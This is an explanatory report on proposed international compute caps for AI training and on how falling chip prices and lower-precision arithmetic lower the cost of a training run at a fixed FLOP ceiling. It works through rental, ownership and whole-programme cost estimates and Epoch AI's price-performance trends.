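# Falling hardware costs and the price of training AI up to a fixed compute ceiling

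## Compute caps and why the cost of reaching one matters

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the amount of arithmetic that any one AI training run may use. Several groups that want governments to halt or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems have drafted treaties around such a ceiling. They reason that inspectors could count the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. No state has yet adopted a cap. The drafts set the ceiling as a fixed number of operations, so as the price of an operation falls, a run at the ceiling costs less and more firms and states can afford one.

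### What a cap counts

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training uses data to adjust the parameters step by step so that the model's outputs improve. A training run is this process from start to finish. Most of a language model's training run is usually pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model, for example to follow instructions.

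All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: roughly, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure a total. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a machine performs each second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Run it for a week and it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that pace one A100 would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the ceilings that treaty drafters have proposed, and 5,300 of them would need a week. (Real runs fall well short of top speed.)

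There is less agreement on which computation to count than on the unit. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because post-training usually added about 1% in 2024 and is impractical to measure, since many developers repeat it on the same model. A recital of the EU's AI Act instead adds up the computation from every stage before release.

The people who draft caps mostly worry about what a model can do, but they limit compute because nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then a ban may come too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, makes this argument in its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting it, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards,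 because the company that supplied the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the model.

Heim and Koessler add that training compute tracks cost. This helps regulators, since a threshold in FLOP covers rich developers and spares small ones. But a fixed ceiling does this less reliably over time because the cost per FLOP keeps falling.

FLOP are still a rough proxy for danger. Some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and some trained with a lot may be harmless, so Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds as a first filter to decide which models to examine. A ban relies on FLOP more heavily than a filter does. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous system, and concludes that the ceiling should be well below the compute used to train today's leading models.

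### Caps and reporting thresholds

Compute thresholds in law have so far imposed duties on developers rather than banned training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may go on training. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the government on models above 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would make it illegal to train another model with that much compute.

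Falling hardware prices create pressure to raise reporting thresholds, but to lower compute caps or enforce them more strictly. As training gets cheaper, more small developers cross a reporting threshold and become subject to requirements that were never meant for them. Heim and Koessler list this among the reasons to raise such a threshold over time. Growth in the largest training runs has a similar effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, while the legal thresholds have not changed. The pressure on caps is different because each additional developer that can afford to reach the limit is also able to break it.

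### The proposed ceilings

In an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti (2023), an advocate of AI limits, proposed a worldwide ban on AI training above an agreed level of compute. The treaty text, which the policy researcher Akash Wasil also worked on, starts with a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and safety regulation above 10^21 FLOP, and requires the parties to meet at least once a year to review these thresholds.

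*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed draft. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would face no oversight. Post-training would have a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody could keep improving an old model without limit. People could still use models that predate the agreement, including those above the cap. A related draft, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, would let the governing council permit larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

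That cap is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimate MIRI uses. MIRI estimates that a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

Other drafters have proposed much higher caps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify a level for the cap. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table also includes Miotti's earlier treaty.

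| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence, regulation or monitoring from (FLOP) | Ban on computing speed above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, and at any given time it costs a thousand times as much to reach. Price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar buys) would have to double about ten times before a run of 10^27 FLOP cost what one of 10^24 costs now. The caps in different drafts would therefore become affordable at quite different times. Miotti's name is on both a 10^24 and a 10^27 proposal, made less than two years apart.

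A machine held to the speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in the last column would need over three years at full speed to perform 10^27 FLOP. Under *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would therefore constrain training long before the limit on total compute did. Cheaper chips would not shorten that time, as long as nobody evades the speed limit.

Some proposals from 2026 don't use FLOP per run as the measure. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, on serving outside customers, and about another 25% on safety work that they publish. In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gave an example in which capabilities research drops from 66% to 20% of compute. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry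 limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't specify a level or a date.

Falling prices would affect these limits too. If the same budget buys more chips each year, a 20% share of a company's chips provides more FLOP. A perplexity limit comes within reach of poorer developers as a FLOP limit does, but probably sooner, because better algorithms also lower perplexity.

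Compute caps are still some way off politically. In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao also reported that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

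Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what cheaper compute does when there is no cap. Money buys operations, and operations buy performance:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here i is the sum a developer spends on compute, b the number of operations it gets, and p the performance of the resulting model. The function f_h is the price-performance of hardware, and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time, and each improvement has two effects. A given performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which is the performance effect.

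Falling costs can greatly widen access. Better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

To show how the effects interact, Pilz and colleagues imagine a big company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance. The big company reaches it first, and as the technology improves, the smaller firm and then the individual reach it too. By then the same improvements have raised the big company's performance further. In practice the gap has tended to widen, since the leaders have also raised their budgets. Capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because whoever finds a dangerous capability first has time to prepare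 defences before it spreads.

A cap removes part of that picture. If B is the ceiling, a law-abiding developer gets

b = min(f_h(i), B)

and once its budget covers B, further spending adds nothing to the size of the run. Cheaper chips no longer carry the leader forward. For everyone whose budget still falls short of B, nothing has changed: each fall in prices brings them closer. The access effect goes on, and the part of the performance effect that comes from hardware stops at the ceiling.

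The paper's closest parallel to a compute cap is its discussion of performance ceilings, where leaders stall because a task such as recognising handwritten digits has little room left for improvement, and smaller developers catch up. The parallel is imperfect because a compute cap fixes compute (b) but lets performance (p) keep rising. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold each year, and their draft would restrict research for that reason. The concern here is hardware progress, which changes only the price of a FLOP.

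Leaders would also keep some advantages under a cap. They could keep private algorithms and better data, run more experiments, and deploy more copies of the finished model. A late entrant (a state or firm that has not trained a model at the cap when the cap takes effect) matches the leaders in run size by reaching the cap, but not necessarily in these other areas.

How long does closing it take? If H is the number of operations that a dollar buys, a run at the ceiling costs C = B / H. If H doubles every T years, C halves every T years, and a developer who can afford only a fraction of today's cost C₀ must wait

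t = T × log₂(C₀ / i)

Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling time of about two years for the price-performance of machine-learning chips between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, reaching a fixed compute cap would cost one tenth as much as today after 6.6 years and one hundredth as much after 13.3. With a doubling time of three years, the same drops would take about 10 and 20 years. The difference matters because agreements of the kind MIRI has in mind might have to last for decades.

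The falling cost of a run at B matters even if the drafters have chosen B well and such a run is safe, because runs that break the cap get cheaper too. A run at ten times the cap costs ten times C (at the same efficiency), so its price halves on the same schedule, and a state outside the agreement faces no legal obstacle to doing one. The drafters also admit that they may have chosen B badly.

Falling hardware requirements also make cheating easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a data center of about 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick for AI hardware), mainly by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 40% of a top speed of 10^15, then 1,000 of them perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. A run at MIRI's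 ceiling therefore already fits in a building that satellites would probably miss, and a run at 10^25 FLOP would too if chips became ten times faster for the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

MIRI's drafters weighed the same trade-off. A higher ceiling is easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it also permits more capable models. The drafters gave the danger of capable models more weight than ease of monitoring. Keeping late entrants from the ceiling then depends largely on cost and access to chips, and so on how fast C falls and whether anything could slow it, such as export controls, a shortage of memory chips or a halt in building chip factories.

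## Turning a FLOP ceiling into a dollar figure

For a developer who rents chips, the number of operations that a dollar buys (the H in C = B / H) depends on the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the rent. Cloud companies charge for AI chips by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), so the calculation has two steps:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

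cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, averaged over the whole run, including interruptions. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because runs stop when hardware breaks.

### The reference case

The worked examples all use the same reference case, an Nvidia H100 with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 40% utilization and a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. Nvidia specifies 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 for 16-bit calculations, which rounds to 10^15. The price is the 16 October 2026 level of an index of completed rentals from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, as reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 40% assumes a competent team, and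 new teams may do worse.

On these assumptions an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.69 million GPU-hours and costs $1.9 million. GPU-hours and cost rise in proportion to the ceiling, so a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million and one of 10^26 costs $190 million. A run at 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's proposal, costs $1.9 billion. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, which costs $190,000, and starts monitoring at runs that cost $19,000.

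The estimate depends heavily on which price is used. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week, which would raise the cost of 10^24 FLOP to $2.5 million. According to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud bills, the large neocloud CoreWeave lists the H100 at $6.16, and at that price the cost would be $4.3 million. But CloudZero also reports that CoreWeave gives discounts of up to 60%, and a developer who wants hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours would negotiate, so an index of completed rentals is the better guide to what such a customer pays.

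### Why MIRI's estimate is lower

MIRI's estimate of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP is about half the figure in the reference case. Scher and colleagues' cost estimates assume October 2025 rents at CoreWeave for the B200, a newer Nvidia GPU, with 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers. CoreWeave listed a server with eight B200s at $68.80 an hour, or $8.60 per GPU. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilization, 10^24 FLOP takes about 123,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.06 million, which matches MIRI's figure.

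MIRI's rent per hour is three times that of the reference case, but each hour yields 5.6 times as many operations. MIRI's cost is lower mainly because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic. A B200 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and the same calculation then gives $2.1 million, slightly more than the reference case. The other two differences nearly cancel because MIRI assumes higher utilization, but CoreWeave's list price is higher per unit of speed.

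### What 8-bit arithmetic does to the bill

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 32-bit number can take billions of different values, a 16-bit number about 65,000, and an 8-bit number 256. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so a chip can process more of them each second. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025), halving the precision often doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. Researchers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training around 2016 and to 8-bit around 2022, and they began publishing 4-bit methods in 2025.

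Rounding errors can spoil the training. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) describes the usual remedy. A program multiplies a small group of numbers by a common scale factor so that they fill the range an 8-bit format can represent, and it stores the factor separately. Early methods used one factor for a whole array, which wasted much of the range when the array held both very large and very small values. Later methods use one for each small block. The parts of training most sensitive to rounding stay in 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

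Because of those remaining parts, a chip that is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic doesn't halve the bill. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small language model on a consumer graphics card, reports that 72% of the computation ran in accelerated 8-bit arithmetic. If that share ran twice as fast and the rest no faster, the whole run would be 1.56 times as fast. The measured speedup was 1.36 times, or 1.34 after allowing for a slight loss of quality. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller gain, a 7% to 22% cut in total training time. In the reference case, a full doubling of speed would lower the price of 10^24 FLOP to $0.95 million, the speedup in *Puro-2B* would lower it to $1.4 million, and a 7% saving would lower it only to $1.8 million. MIRI's figure assumes half of the 8-bit peak, which is high for a run that does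 part of its work in 16-bit.

Whether 8-bit training makes a cap cheaper to reach also depends on how the cap counts operations. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and trains the same model on the same data performs as many operations as before, in less time. If the cap counts every operation equally, whatever its width, reaching the ceiling costs less. If an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, a run at the ceiling costs about the same, but the developer can perform up to twice as many operations and ends up with a more capable model.

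Scher and colleagues chose the first method for low-precision numbers. Their draft counts operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Every 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, so nobody can fit a larger model under the cap by using lower precision. Under this rule, however, each successful move to lower precision makes the ceiling cheaper to reach, and 4-bit training would do so again if it proves workable at scale.

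Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting other widths. Read literally, it would not count most of the arithmetic in modern training runs. If negotiators counted a 16-bit operation as half a FLOP and an 8-bit one as a quarter, Miotti's 10^24 ceiling would allow 2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit or 4 × 10^24 in 8-bit. A run at that ceiling would cost $3.8 million in the reference case, which uses 16-bit. Both drafts set the ceiling at 10^24, but the number of operations they allow could differ by a factor of two to four.

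The same assumptions affect how long a small hidden cluster would need for a training run. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored, would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. That implies 10^15 FLOP/s from each chip, the H100's entire 16-bit peak or half its 8-bit peak. In the reference case, the 16 chips would need about five years.

### Owning instead of renting

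A developer that buys chips pays for them once and can use them for years. To find the cost of a single run, it has to spread the purchase price over the chips' service life, which accountants call amortization, and add the running costs:

cost per GPU-hour = (purchase price / (8,760 × years of service) + housing) / share of hours in use + electricity

The purchase price of a GPU includes its share of the server and of the network that links the servers. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adds 23% to server prices for networking, which brings the total to $38,000 per GPU. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives $3 to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 current GPUs, or $30,000 to $50,000 each, though it relies partly on a consultancy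 for that estimate. A round price of $40,000 per GPU is consistent with these figures.

Over four years of constant use, $40,000 per GPU comes to $1.14 per GPU-hour. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, which costs about 15 cents per GPU-hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the building, cooling and maintenance add 25 cents, the owner pays $1.54 per GPU-hour, and a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.1 million instead of $1.9 million.

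Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap when they estimated the cost of leading models from 2016 to 2023 by both methods. Rental prices gave estimates about twice as high on average. Part of the difference is the cloud company's profit, and part is the cost of its idle chips. In this example, owning is cheaper than renting only if the chips are in use for more than about 54% of their four years. A state that wants to train one model and has no other use for the hardware would probably do better to rent, if a cloud company will accept it as a customer.

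Cottier and colleagues let a chip's value fall by about 28% a year instead of assuming a fixed service life. That was the rate at which new chips were improving on old ones in computing speed per dollar. A $40,000 GPU would lose $11,000 in the first year, or $1.26 per hour, and less in each later year. Hardware progress thus makes an owner's next purchase cheaper, but it also makes the chips already bought lose value faster.

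The amortized cost is still a poor guide to who can afford a run, because an owner has to pay for all the chips before training starts. A 90-day run uses about a sixteenth of a chip's four-year service life, so buying the chips costs about 16 times the run's amortized share. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, although the final run accounted for only $40 million in hardware and energy. The table repeats the example above for each ceiling.

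| Ceiling (FLOP) | Rent for the run | Cost of the run to an owner | GPUs needed to finish in 90 days | Purchase price of those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.9 million | $1.1 million | 320 | $13 million |
| 10^25 | $19 million | $11 million | 3,200 | $130 million |
| 10^26 | $190 million | $110 million | 32,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 10^27 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 320,000 | $13 billion |

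A developer that spreads a run of 10^24 FLOP over a whole year needs less money at the start, about $3.2 million for 80 GPUs. It can also sell the chips afterwards or borrow against them, though interest would add to the cost, and neither Cottier and colleagues nor the example above includes it. If the developer rents instead, the cloud company pays for the chips up front. The rental market therefore matters a lot to a late entrant, and losing access to it would raise the entry price by far more than the gap between $1.1 million and $1.9 million.

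### The final run and the rest of the programme

All of these figures cover only the final training run, which produces the model. The cost of the whole programme also includes experiments, failed runs, data and staff. A compute cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, so it doesn't limit the programme's total cost.

Cottier and colleagues estimated how much compute developers use over a whole project. In one of their better-documented cases, BLOOM, a multilingual model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022, the final run took only 37% of the project's energy. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. From such cases, Cottier and colleagues concluded that total compute is probably 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. This raised their hardware estimate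 for GPT-4 to $90 million.

Cottier and colleagues then added salaries for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, research staff (including their equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figures are the weakest, because the researchers had to guess how much time most of the listed contributors had spent on each model. The totals leave out data purchases and buildings. The four models also date from 2020 to 2023, and the ratio of experiments to final run may have changed since. Woodward and Rogoyski still rely on these percentages in 2026. They call the training run "only the visible tip" of the spending and estimate that current leading programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but that estimate comes from the same consultancy.

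People mixed up the two costs in the argument over DeepSeek-V3, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training it at $5.576 million. This figure assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour for 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. It drew wide attention because the model performed nearly as well as American ones that had reportedly cost many times more.

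The number of GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the model's size and training data and estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a tenth below DeepSeek's number. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is much lower than DeepSeek's only because it assumes a rental price of a little over $1 per GPU-hour.

The $5.6 million covers only part of what DeepSeek spent on developing the model, and the technical report doesn't claim otherwise. It excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. DeepSeek had also tested two central parts of the design in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2. With the multipliers that Cottier and colleagues used, total compute would come to between $7 million and $22 million, with a median of $12 million, and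 salaries would raise the median to between $17 million and $24 million. These estimates are rough because the multipliers come from other companies, mostly with American salaries. DeepSeek trained on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, which at $40,000 each would cost about $80 million to buy.

DeepSeek-V3 is also a useful check on the reference case. Scher and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek needed 0.93 million GPU-hours for each 10^24, a third more than the reference case assumes. At $2.74 an hour, that is $2.5 million. Although the run did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, each GPU averaged only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 15% of its 8-bit peak. The H800's slower links may explain some of this. But a skilled team on this hardware still fell far short of the 50% that MIRI assumes, so $1.9 million for 10^24 FLOP looks closer to the cost of a real run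 than $1 million does.

Falling chip prices reduce the programme cost more slowly than the final-run cost, because salaries don't fall with them. Suppose a programme spends 65% on compute and 35% on staff, a split within the ranges Cottier and colleagues report. After the price of compute has halved three times, the final run costs an eighth of its original price, but the whole programme still costs 43% of its original total. A late entrant can save on staff and experiments by copying published methods, and then its total cost falls more nearly in line with chip prices.

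## How fast AI chips have become cheaper per operation

The faster chips improve per dollar, the sooner a poorer developer can afford a training run at the compute ceiling. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware, measured this improvement for chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The average dollar bought about 49% more computing speed each year, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. At that rate, the hardware for a fixed run becomes ten times cheaper in a little under six years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still shows the same rate. But nearly all of the 2023–2025 gain came in about eighteen months, as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, and other methods give slower rates.

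### What Epoch AI measured

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI calculated each chip's speed by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.6 × 10^16 "bit-operations". Counting bits keeps a chip from looking twice as fast because it works with numbers half as long. At the $26,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100 in 2025, a dollar buys about 6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second.

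For each quarter, Epoch AI then added up the speed of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

This average is weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half of the spending counts for half of the average. Epoch AI converted all prices to late-2025 dollars and fitted an exponential curve to the twelve quarterly figures. The curve rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

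The quarterly averages below are derived from Epoch AI's published figures. The last column shows the share of spending that went to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the main products of its Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
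| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year. Most of the money went to the H100, whose price Epoch AI puts at $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. The GB200 then offered almost twice the H100's performance per dollar, and the average roughly doubled each year while the GB200 and GB300 took over. That shift was mostly complete by the end of 2025, and the average rose only 2% to 3% in the last quarter.

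The 49% therefore depends on a single change of chip generation, from the H100 to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, less than the fitted curve, because both quarters fall on flat stretches of the path. The 90% interval has the same weakness, because it describes only how well a curve fits these twelve quarters. The next generation may not improve on Blackwell as much as Blackwell improved on the H100.

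### Why earlier estimates were slower

Earlier work mostly found that price-performance doubled every two to three years. In a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32% a year. It doubled every 2.1 years for the 26 of those GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI judged a doubling time below two years implausible. Older estimates by other groups ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

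Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) again found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) reported that rate for leading chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still describes a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

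Much of the disagreement comes from counting different operations. The two older Epoch AI studies used 32-bit arithmetic because its data go back furthest. Since about 2017, Nvidia has put most of its effort into tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices and work fastest on numbers with fewer bits. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a 32-bit trend leaves out most of the speed a developer gets for the money. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses 32-bit speed and warns readers of this limitation.

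The older studies also weighted chips differently, treating each GPU model as one data point at its release date regardless of how many units it sold. The 2026 average changes with what buyers purchase, so it can stay flat for a year after a better chip comes out and then jump. It can also rise without any new chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom, measured by computing capacity, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. TPUs score far higher per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs, so a larger share of TPUs would raise the average even if a foreign government had no new chips available to buy.

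The measurements also calculate price differently. For leading data-center GPUs, Epoch AI earlier divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The 2026 measurement uses the price of the chip alone and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. Consumer prices suit the question of who can afford a run because they reflect what else a treasury could have bought with the same money.

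A comparison over a longer period supports the faster rate. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. A 37-fold gain in nine years is also a doubling every 1.7 years. However, that period includes the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

### What the 49% leaves out

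Training runs typically reach 20% to 70% of their chips' peak speed, according to Epoch AI. This wouldn't affect the trend if the share stayed the same from one chip generation to the next. But the share may be falling, because the speed at which chips can read from memory has doubled only about every four years, while computing speed has doubled every 2.3 years.

The prices are estimates. Nvidia publishes no list price for most of these chips, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines press reports, analysts' figures and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. It puts the GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 and the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000. Every chip except the H100 has a single price for its whole time on sale, so the series misses later price changes for those chips. Prices are even less certain for buyers in China and other restricted markets.

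Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, and Epoch AI prices these at about what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e accounted for 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 but 11% of the computing speed. A late entrant couldn't have bought them at those prices, and anyone renting them also pays Google's or Amazon's margin.

Another problem is that the newest chips gain most of their speed in the shortest number formats. Epoch AI's scores and prices imply that it rates the GB300 as about 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, Nvidia achieved this on the same manufacturing process by replacing some of the circuits for longer numbers with more 4-bit ones. Few developers train large models in 4-bit arithmetic yet. If the GB300 is counted as no faster than the GB200, the same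 curve fitted to the same data rises by about 40% a year instead of 49%.

For some ceilings, a measure that adjusts for bit width errs in the other direction. Under the counting rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training makes the ceiling cheaper to reach. The measure leaves out that saving, which is in addition to the trend it shows.

### Where the gains come from

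Chips gain speed per dollar partly through better manufacturing. Every few years, chip factories move to a new process, or node, that fits more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on the same area of silicon. Epoch AI found that the number of transistors on machine-learning chips doubled about every 2.9 years. Chip speed grew faster than the number of transistors, so better design must have produced the rest of the gain.

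Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, compare the GPU in Nvidia's 2026 generation, also called Vera Rubin, with the GB200's and trace a 3.5-fold increase in 4-bit speed to three changes that multiply together. The new GPU has 224 processing units instead of 160 (a factor of 1.4), the tensor cores in each unit are twice as wide, and the clock runs 25% faster.

The new 3-nanometre process helps explain the added units, and the chip has 60% more transistors. But the doubled width applies only to 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, which matches the growth in transistors. Chu and colleagues think Nvidia is betting that most training will move to 8-bit and 4-bit formats. They also note that Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, against 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. Some of the extra speed therefore comes with a larger power bill, which a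 measure based on purchase prices omits.

Nvidia's advertised figures make the gain look larger still. The company says Rubin can perform 50 × 10^15 operations per second when running finished models in 4-bit arithmetic and 35 × 10^15 when training. The higher figure depends on the chip skipping many multiplications by zero, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well. Training figures should use the lower number.

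### What Vera Rubin costs

Epoch AI's series ends before Rubin, but analysts have estimated the new chip's price. According to Tom's Hardware, the bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per GPU and a complete rack of 72 to cost about $7.8 million. On Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 in 2025 scores 1, a Rubin GPU at $55,000 would score about 4.2, roughly 80% more than the GB300's 2.3. Volume deliveries of the two chips began a little over a year apart, so a gain of that size would match or beat the trend.

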